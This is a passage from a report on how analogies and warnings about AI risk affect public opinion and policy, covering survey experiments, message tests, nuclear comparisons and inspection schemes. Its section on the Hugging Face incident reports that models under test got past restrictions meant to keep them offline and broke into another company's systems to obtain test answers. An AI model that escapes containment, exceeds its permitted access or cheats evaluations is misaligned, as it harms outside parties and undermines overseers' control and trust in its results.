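Here *p*₁ is 0.50 and *p*₂ is 0.55. The number 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. This gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.2500 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

A slightly more exact formula gives 1,565 people per group. Rounding that up to 1,570 makes a total of 6,280, or about 6,300, for the three comparison groups and the control group.

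Correcting for three comparisons would require even more people, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. A standard correction divides the 5% threshold by three, which raises the requirement to about 2,080 people per group, or 8,300 in all. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52%, which is quite possible for a single phrase, would take about 9,800 people per group.

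Removing the comparison from the control version could also make it less vivid. Thibodeau and Boroditsky raised this objection to treating "problem" as a neutral substitute for "beast". An article comparing AI to the atomic bomb might likewise frighten people just by mentioning mass death. An additional group could read an equally alarming opening with no comparison, such as a plain account of how AI might help someone cause a disaster. If that opening had the same effect as the bomb comparison, the alarming content would explain the effect, not the analogy.

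Besides worry, the questions should cover support for specific policies and expectations about AI. If people reason from a comparison, the bomb version should increase support for treaties and inspections, and the gold rush version should increase support for property rules and competition law. Readers of the holodeck version should expect wider access to AI and failures that are easy to repair. If the bomb version instead raises support for every kind of restriction equally, it has probably made readers feel dread without giving them any particular belief about AI.

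Finally, the researchers should test each comparison as a passing phrase and as a paragraph that explains its implications, which would double the number of groups. They should also question the same people again a month later, without repeating the comparison, because an effect that disappears within weeks could hardly explain a rise in concern that has lasted since 2023.

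## Experiments on warnings: how people receive arguments about AI safety

A warning that explains how AI could go wrong should influence people more than a passing metaphor, but perhaps not in the way its writers want. Some critics say warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Others say they sound too much like science fiction to be believed. People who give these warnings reply that a danger this large deserves attention even if it is uncertain.

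### The charge of distraction

In 2023, after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later, the *Washington Post* called the danger "purely hypothetical". *Big bang, low bar* quotes both and responds with the principle in its title, that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

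The dispute has continued. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders warned that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the sociologist Alex Hanna was disappointed that Sanders had moved closer to the "doomers". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is harsher in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. She regards AI companies' warnings as "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt by an industry to shape its own rules, and thinks the companies should answer for their conduct under existing laws.

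The complaint about science fiction is older. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* remarked that thought experiments about runaway AI are easy to talk about because they make wonderful stories, but that this doesn't make runaway AI the greatest risk.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into two steps. Talk of existential risk must lead to something else, such as more hype and investment, and that must draw attention away from present harms. Either step could be wrong. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case the fear didn't cause the investment. Investment in AI also need not stop anyone from dealing with biased software. But technology executives who resist regulation and recommend regulating themselves could well distract from present harms, according to the paper.

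Critics who call warnings about extinction a distraction may mean that readers who worry about extinction worry less about bias or lost jobs. They may also mean that newspapers, funders and governments spend their limited time on the wrong problem. An experiment can test the claim about readers fairly easily, but not the claim about institutions.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

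Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about readers in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not differ between the groups.

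Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing existential harm, present-day harm and benefits. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the changes in these ratings among people who had read about existential risk.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5)** | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
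| **AI's capability to cause present harm (1–5)** | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| **Likelihood of present harm (1–10)** | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| **Impact of present harm (1–10)** | – | −0.42 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The labels in the table apply after a correction for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

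The headlines about extinction made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. In the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale for the same question, the rise was only about 3% of the range and was no longer significant after the correction.

Only one result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would have less impact, though the difference only just missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not replicate it. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction became more inclined to think AI could cause present harm, which is the opposite of distraction. Learning about one danger of a technology may make people warier of it in general.

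In the third experiment, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange, because extinction would be far worse than biased hiring. A scale that stops at ten may be too short to show the difference, or participants may not have pictured extinction when they answered.

Because the control group read nothing, the experiments are a good test of whether a warning about extinction removes a worry that people already have. But if a newspaper editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about faulty facial recognition, readers may never learn about the faulty software, even though the extinction story has not made them care any less.

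For the same reason, having people read an argument once cannot show what happens to funding or to a parliament's timetable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding about individuals but leaves the effect on institutions open. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to argue that such fears were a distraction, but has since said he was wrong. He now thinks that campaigners against present harms and campaigners against catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work, even though they seldom cooperate. His change of mind is informative, but nobody has measured how much attention each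 cause would have received without the other.

### Fear, hope and the policies they favour

People who warn about catastrophe have to choose a tone. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly divided about 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read different articles, and the control group read none. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either because criminals or governments misused them or because people lost control of them. The fearful article dealt only with these dangers. The hopeful one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and ended with hope.

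The fearful article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fearful article gave the risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, those shares are about 27 people and six. The fearful article also cut the share who gave the lowest rating to about a third of the control group's. Readers found it less credible than the other articles, so it might have had a larger effect if they had believed it more.

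Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. (The question is itself a comparison, but every group got the same one.) All three articles raised support. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. People were more likely to support regulation if they felt afraid or if they thought regulation would work, and the hopeful article gave its readers more reason to think it would.

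The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Readers who felt more hopeful tended to support a pause less, perhaps because they thought researchers were already solving the problem and saw less need to stop them. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more willing to read about the risks or discuss them with others.

Roniger wrote all three articles, one for each tone, so some other difference between them could explain the results. The links between people's emotions and their views are weaker evidence than the effects of the articles, because people were randomly assigned an article but not an emotion. Someone who already distrusted AI might have both felt more fear and wanted a pause. Roniger advises caution because she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. The most useful finding is that the most frightening tone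 was not clearly the best at winning support for regulation.

### Which message would make people act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings about AI would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

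The four authors have an interest in the answer. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The authors fear catastrophic risks and want governments to reduce them, so their advice to talk about something else is unexpected.

Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. In its simplest form, a message's score in this kind of test is

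*score* = (*times chosen as most compelling* − *times chosen as least compelling*) / *times shown*

Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). The method prevents people from calling every message important, which they can do when they rate messages one at a time.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Inequality and mental health did worse, though one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the score for mental health. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

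The test by Trippenbach and colleagues only compared six themes with each other, so it can't support their conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Participants picked a worst message every time they picked a best one, so some theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. Every participant read messages, so the test also can't show whether a message about extinction makes people more or less likely to act than no message would. Roniger's experiment did include such a comparison, and articles about catastrophe slightly increased people's willingness to discuss the subject. The two results are compatible, because a warning about extinction may have a small effect and a warning about jobs a larger one.

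Choosing a message as compelling also doesn't mean a person will act on it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore worry people a great deal but lead few of them to sign petitions.

The authors attribute the poor result for existential risk to three habits of mind: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes large, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Research on other subjects supports all three, but the authors acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these habits affect how people respond to warnings about AI. Their suggestion that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such warnings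 goes much too far, since people in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Roniger did respond.

The paper also cites Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out, but stayed rare. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose after news reports about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. This suggests that news of one family's tragedy can raise more interest in regulation than a statement about all of humanity. But searches are a poor measure of support, because a person who already wants AI regulated has no need to look it up.

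Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests against future superintelligence can attract only a limited number of people. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed to protect jobs and children will also reduce catastrophic risks. Safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers could serve both purposes. They admit that a campaign about children might instead lead to age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing about loss of control. People may also feel misled if they discover that a campaign about jobs is mainly intended to prevent extinction.

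### What happened at Hugging Face

All of these studies took place before the summer of 2026, when an AI system outside any laboratory exercise did something close to what the warnings describe. That July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to keep them off the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models got around this restriction and, to find the answers to the test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets programmers share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

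OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) describes the incident as a "warning shot" because AI agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". The phrase "went rogue" in the title of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, suggests a machine in revolt. The models were trying to cheat on a test, much as the boat-racing agent collected points without finishing the race. The incident doesn't show that such a system could keep control, since people at both companies were able to shut the activity down.

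### From conjecture to news

The consulting firm Engagious, which NPR (2026) describes as a messaging firm, tested warnings about AI on Americans just as this story was coming out. It also runs monthly discussions with swing voters. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) covers groups held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show their reaction to each part. The summary doesn't name a client or give the number of participants, but its purpose is fairly clear because it recommends a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails".

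In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, people had regarded the risk as conjecture in the first round but saw it as real in the second.

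Focus groups are good for finding out how people understand a message, which words put them off and what it reminds them of. They cannot show how common a reaction is, because a few dozen people do not represent a country and one confident speaker can sway the rest of the group. These groups also cannot show that the incident caused the change, because Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts and made other changes to the script between rounds. The August script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanising. An experiment would give everyone the same script but include the incident for only half of them.

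The groups also heard an optimistic script against regulation, which they found weak. The firm that wrote it was looking for the best case for regulation and may not have made the opposing case as strong as it could be, so this result is little evidence of how persuasive the argument would be in a real campaign.

### Worry and policy

The experiments and focus groups mostly show that warnings increase concern about catastrophe. The findings are less consistent about what people then want. In the Engagious groups, participants supported six specific measures, such as government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. In Roniger's experiment, fear mattered most for support for the pause. Campaigners may therefore need to raise little fear to win support for ordinary safety rules, which most Americans already favour, but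 much more to win support for stopping development.

Confidence that rules will work also seems to matter, as it did in Roniger's experiment. Some liberals in the Engagious groups liked the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that officials could enforce them. Conservatives mistrusted "more regulation" in general but grudgingly accepted particular rules. Making warnings more frightening would not address these doubts.

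A real incident does not settle which policy is right either. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, took the break-in as proof that safety requires openness and broad access to AI for defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Someone else could conclude from the same event that nobody should have broad access to such models.

### Does it help to sound like science fiction or nuclear war?

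Trippenbach and colleagues think films such as *The Terminator* help people imagine a loss of control but leave them feeling that it belongs with superhero villains. The Engagious groups suggest that it matters whether people hear about a real case first. After hearing about Hugging Face, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, apparently to make sense of something they now believed. In Fortune (2026), a reporter compared a printed report on the incident to a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel" without doubting that it was true. A resemblance to fiction may therefore help people grasp a warning based on a real case, but make it easy to dismiss one that isn't. The earlier experiment with pictures of film villains fits this idea, because the pictures reduced support for AI most when they appeared with a written warning.

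None of these studies tested a comparison with nuclear weapons. The nearest evidence comes from the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, where messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk. People may find it easier to believe that AI could help someone use a familiar weapon than that it could act on its own. Trippenbach and colleagues give a similar reason for the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and many of them remembered the Second World War. A speaker who compares AI to the bomb draws on those memories, but still has to convince the listener that AI could do comparable damage.

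The Hugging Face incident gives people an example from AI itself. If people ignore extinction because nothing like a loss of control has ever happened, as Trippenbach and colleagues propose, their test from October 2025 may already be out of date. By October 2026, worries about losing control of AI had "burst into the national conversation", according to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026). But people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so one memorable break-in could make them overestimate the danger, just as the lack of an example could have made them underestimate it.

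Many people in the Engagious groups changed their minds after hearing about a break-in that killed nobody. This counts against the assumption, made by people who expect governments to act only after an "AI Hiroshima", that nothing smaller will convince the public.

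## The policy record: how comparisons enter laws, proposals and strategy

Lawyers, officials and their advisers also use comparisons. They write down much of their reasoning, so comparisons are easy to find in reports, orders and court papers. It is much harder to tell whether one changed anyone's decision.

### From the laboratory to the courtroom

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas compiled the Institute for Law & AI's list of 55 comparisons for AI, which fall into five groups: what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what they use it for (a judge, a weapon) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). Maas notes which policy questions each comparison raises. People who see AI as a "critical strategic asset" like nuclear weapons will think about races between states, while those who see it as an ordinary product will think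 about safety standards. The list includes the frontier but not the gold rush or the holodeck.

Maas argues that a comparison can have an effect at five stages, from a technology's invention to the laws that govern it.

| Stage | What a comparison can affect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Invention** | Which projects attract engineers and money | The phrase "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1 |
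| **Research** | Which experts study the effects | Comparing software code to legal text drew in legal scholars |
| **Agenda** | Which dangers officials take up | Stress on gruesome injuries helped campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, but did less for the campaign against "killer robots" |
| **Policymaking** | Which remedies seem to fit | Early debates on nanotechnology drew on asbestos and genetically modified organisms |
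| **Laws and courts** | Which existing rules apply | Artists suing the makers of image generators call them collage tools, while others compare them to an art inspector taking measurements |

The argument is strongest for the courts, because judges routinely reason by comparing new cases with old ones. For instance, American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. If a court compares a chatbot to a search engine, its developer may share some of that protection. If the court instead regards the chatbot as the author of its answers, the developer may have to pay for the false ones.

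Evidence for the policymaking stage is weaker. Maas cites the 2011 experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus, but its effect shrank or disappeared in later tests. Maas also gives a case from internet policy, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*. The US military described the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space, which helped to justify creating US Cyber Command. But in 2008 malicious software got into the Pentagon's classified networks, which gave the military a reason to reorganise regardless of what it called the internet. The word may have influenced the form of the new organisation more than the decision to create it.

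### What researchers take from nuclear history

Nuclear history is a popular source of ideas for governing AI. The peace researcher Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", then checked their reference lists for more. Each work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance, examine a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and make recommendations. Hatz excluded works that only proposed extending existing treaties to AI weapons.

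These rules suit a survey of lessons, but they exclude most authors who think little can be learned from nuclear history. The review can therefore show how researchers use the comparison, but not how many find it useful.

The 43 works deal with four problems. The table gives an example of each.

| Problem | Nuclear source | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Controlling a new technology early** | Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project | Secrets leak, so developers should not leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI |
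| **Rivalry between states** | The arms race | Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous |
| **International bodies and treaties** | The verification of arms control | Inspectors should concentrate on chips, because software is hard to check |
| **Safety rules at home** | The regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that certain risks are below a limit set in advance |

In one model of technology races, which combines the logic of nuclear rivalry with that of patent competition, spending more on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Most of the researchers reject the phrase "arms race" for AI development as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They accept it more readily for military uses.

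Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI to nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, warnings about what went wrong, and examples of bolder policies than officials would normally discuss. Working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI also teaches researchers something about AI.

### The plan that failed

The Baruch Plan is both a warning and an example of boldness. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations on behalf of the United States. Under the plan, an international authority would control uranium and other raw materials, and only that authority could do dangerous nuclear work. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

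The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the weapons first and controls later. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have had to stop work on a bomb while the United States still had several. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to raise the same objection to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This is a problem for proposals in which a club of advanced states shares the benefits of AI with members but denies chips to everyone else.

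A fairer plan might have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and Soviet spies were supplying American designs. Other researchers in Hatz's review also blame Cold War tensions, excessive secrecy, American domestic politics and states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. A single failure with so many possible causes can't show which would matter most for AI.

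Boudreaux and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. If they are right, an AI treaty may have to wait until the United States and China both see restraint as in their own interest. The plan still shows that a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon once offered to hand it over under certain conditions.

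### What would an atomic agency for AI inspect?

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most capable AI projects. The IAEA checks whether states are diverting nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons.

Much of its work is a form of bookkeeping. States declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, seal containers and compare the results with the plant's records. They then calculate how much is missing:

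*material unaccounted for* = *opening stock* + *receipts* − *shipments* − *closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 150 and has 548 left. Two kilograms are missing, though measurement error may explain some of that. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so inspectors aim to notice a loss of that size before anyone could make a weapon from it.

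For AI, the counterpart of plutonium would be computing power. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so an agency could register them and send inspectors to the data centres that use them. The inspectors could then do a similar calculation, because training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations:

*operations* = *number of chips* × *operations per second* × *share of capacity used* × *seconds*

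EU law places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, normally when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. One chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of its capacity, would need 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or almost 800 years, to do that many. Ten thousand such chips would need 29 days. An inspector who knew that a company had 10,000 of them could ask for records of their use over the year. A month missing from those records would be like plutonium missing from a nuclear inventory, because the chips could have trained a model above the threshold in that time.

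The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material fails in several ways. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect than hidden plutonium. Even with nuclear material, inspectors can miss what a state does not declare. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq worked on a bomb in secret while the IAEA regularly checked its declared uranium.

Counting chips also reveals little about how they are used, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer everyday questions. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics, but better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer computing operations, so any legal threshold would need frequent revision. Counting chips would also do nothing about copies of a published model.

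An AI agency would probably also have the IAEA's trouble with enforcement. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, but it can't force the state to admit inspectors. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. States also agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of the bomb after Hiroshima.

Most of the researchers in Hatz's review therefore advise against simply copying the IAEA. One of them, Mauricio Baker, is more hopeful about inspection and argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear treaties, provided governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. The United Nations has so far chosen something much weaker, a scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence, as the UN's climate panel does, and has no inspectors.

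### Manhattan Projects

American officials have also used nuclear history to argue for building AI faster. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. It suggested long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, whereas the army ran the original Manhattan Project and the government owned the plants.

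Gibbons notes that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Wright was visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which began as part of the original project. According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the Energy Department also posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win. The department's leaders have their own reason to use the comparison. The department runs the laboratories that the Manhattan Project created, so the comparison makes it look like the natural home for a national AI effort.

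The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, compares AI to the space race, which the United States won without a war. It recommended less regulation, faster construction of data centres and stronger controls on chip exports. In November 2025 President Donald Trump returned to the atomic bomb comparison in the order that created the Genesis Mission, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order told the Energy Department to combine government scientific data and supercomputers in one platform, where researchers could train and use AI models. The programme was neither secret nor meant to build a weapon, so it had little in common with the Manhattan Project beyond its urgency.

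Other strategists have used nuclear history to argue against a Manhattan Project for AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that rivals would try to stop any state from building a system that could dominate them. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", an adaptation of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. If one state came close to building superintelligent AI for itself alone, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter each state from trying.

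The adaptation changes how deterrence works. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everybody can see, but under the AI version a state would have to strike before its rival succeeded, based on a guess about how close the rival was. A wrong guess could start a war over a project that was years from success.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is built on product safety law instead. Before selling an AI system for a high-risk use, such as sorting job applications, a company must assess the system's risks, document how it works and show that it meets the legal requirements. The company can then attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys. Maas warns that treating AI as a product can overlook dangers that arise during development, and rights violations that don't look like consumer injuries. EU legislators dealt with part of this problem by banning some uses.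 After ChatGPT appeared, they also added rules for general-purpose models, because a model with thousands of uses has no single purpose to test it for.

### Is the nuclear comparison leading policy astray?

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons argues that commentators have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb: who has the power to decide, how safety works, and the Manhattan Project as a model for AI development.

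On the first, Gibbons finds the comparison partly helpful. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons first, and in some other nuclear-armed countries more than one person makes the decision. This suggests that the head of an AI company shouldn't be able to release a dangerous model alone. But such a rule would not stop people from misusing models after their release. Gibbons wants the US government to have time to prepare for that misuse, and a programme dedicated to racing would leave it less time.

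Hatz's review, published a year earlier, addresses this kind of criticism. Hatz argues that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons don't make the comparison useless, because researchers can borrow a concept or learn from a mistake even if the two aren't alike. Since policymakers already use the comparison, Hatz thinks researchers should keep examining it critically.

This defends careful research well, but Gibbons is concerned with policy. A researcher writing about the Baruch Plan can spend pages on how AI differs from uranium, while an official who says "Manhattan Project 2" mentions no differences and implies that speed is what matters. Officials went on talking about a race even though most researchers in Hatz's review had already rejected the idea that AI development as a whole is an arms race.

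### What gets a legislator's attention?

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the best experiment on how politicians respond to different descriptions of AI. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. A message contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, only the think tank's background. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics. The competition story was about growing rivalry with China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition.

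The researchers recorded who clicked on links to learn more and who signed up for or attended an online seminar. Engagement was 28% higher with expert information than in the control group, and 34% higher with stories. These increases are relative, so if 100 offices engaged in the control group, 134 would engage in a story group of the same size. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff put the effect of stories at 30%. With either figure, stories worked about as well as expert information, even on a technical subject.

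Messages about competition did no better than messages about ethics in either party. People who want to interest American legislators in AI evidently don't have to talk about a race with China. However, the experiment took place before ChatGPT was released, when few legislators had firm views on AI.

It also measured attention rather than agreement, since a legislator may click on a link and still vote the other way. *Limits of Lobbying*, which is not about AI, reports four experiments in which three lobbyists gave expert information to members of two state legislatures. The researchers found no evidence that this changed the legislators' positions, but the same information did have an effect when it came from a member of the legislature's staff. A comparison may likewise matter less than who makes it. Neither set of experiments tested an analogy, so they don't show whether calling AI a bomb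 would change a legislator's vote.

### Did the comparison come before the policy?

People who want a policy choose their comparisons deliberately. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) describes how they promote economic, geopolitical and ethical frames to influence which problems and solutions officials consider. Using statistical models of how messages changed over time, Schiff found that public attention to AI tended to come before federal policymakers' attention, but that the public had no special influence on how much policymakers talked about ethics. According to *Looking through a policy window*, campaigners for AI ethics won a lot of attention in Washington, but officials mostly added the campaigners' concerns to a strategy that was still about economic growth and international rivalry.

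The order of events also suggests that some comparisons justify policies that already exist. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, two years before the commission called for a Manhattan Project. That proposal therefore did not prompt the restrictions, though officials may already have thought of AI as a race.

Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 are a further test, because the policy changed while the comparison stayed the same. On 14 September, Trump wrote that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He linked calls for guardrails to warnings about climate change, which he also called a hoax, and said only China was happy about the opposition to AI. *Trump says developing AI is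 a critical race, downplaying fears* (Feng and Martínez, 2026) reported the same argument about a race with China.

Two weeks later, Trump announced an accord with the heads of AI companies that included internal and external reviews of the technology (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

On 4 October Trump created an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). It is due to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). By 9 November Trump was open to guardrails but did not want them to leave the United States far behind China,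 according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

Within two months, the comparison to a race with China had accompanied a rejection of guardrails, a voluntary accord and an openness to rules. Because it accompanied all three positions, the comparison cannot by itself explain why Trump moved from one to another. It may still have limited his options, since a president who believes the country is in a race is unlikely to agree to halt AI development.

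Events may matter more than comparisons. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but the researchers could not rule out other causes. One candidate is the one-sentence statement that put AI alongside nuclear war, which appeared while the second survey was under way. ChatGPT is a more likely reason for such a large change, because officials could try it for themselves.

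Comparisons have influenced the design of policies more clearly. The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction is modelled on mutual assured destruction, and the plans for an AI inspectorate borrow their methods from the IAEA, though neither proposal is in force. The EU's AI Act, which is in force, takes its assessments and CE marks from product law. The comparison with products was one reason for that design, but the EU also has broad powers to set common rules for its single market and already had a system for checking products. European legislators would probably have regulated AI whatever they compared it to, but a different comparison might have led them to write a different kind of law.
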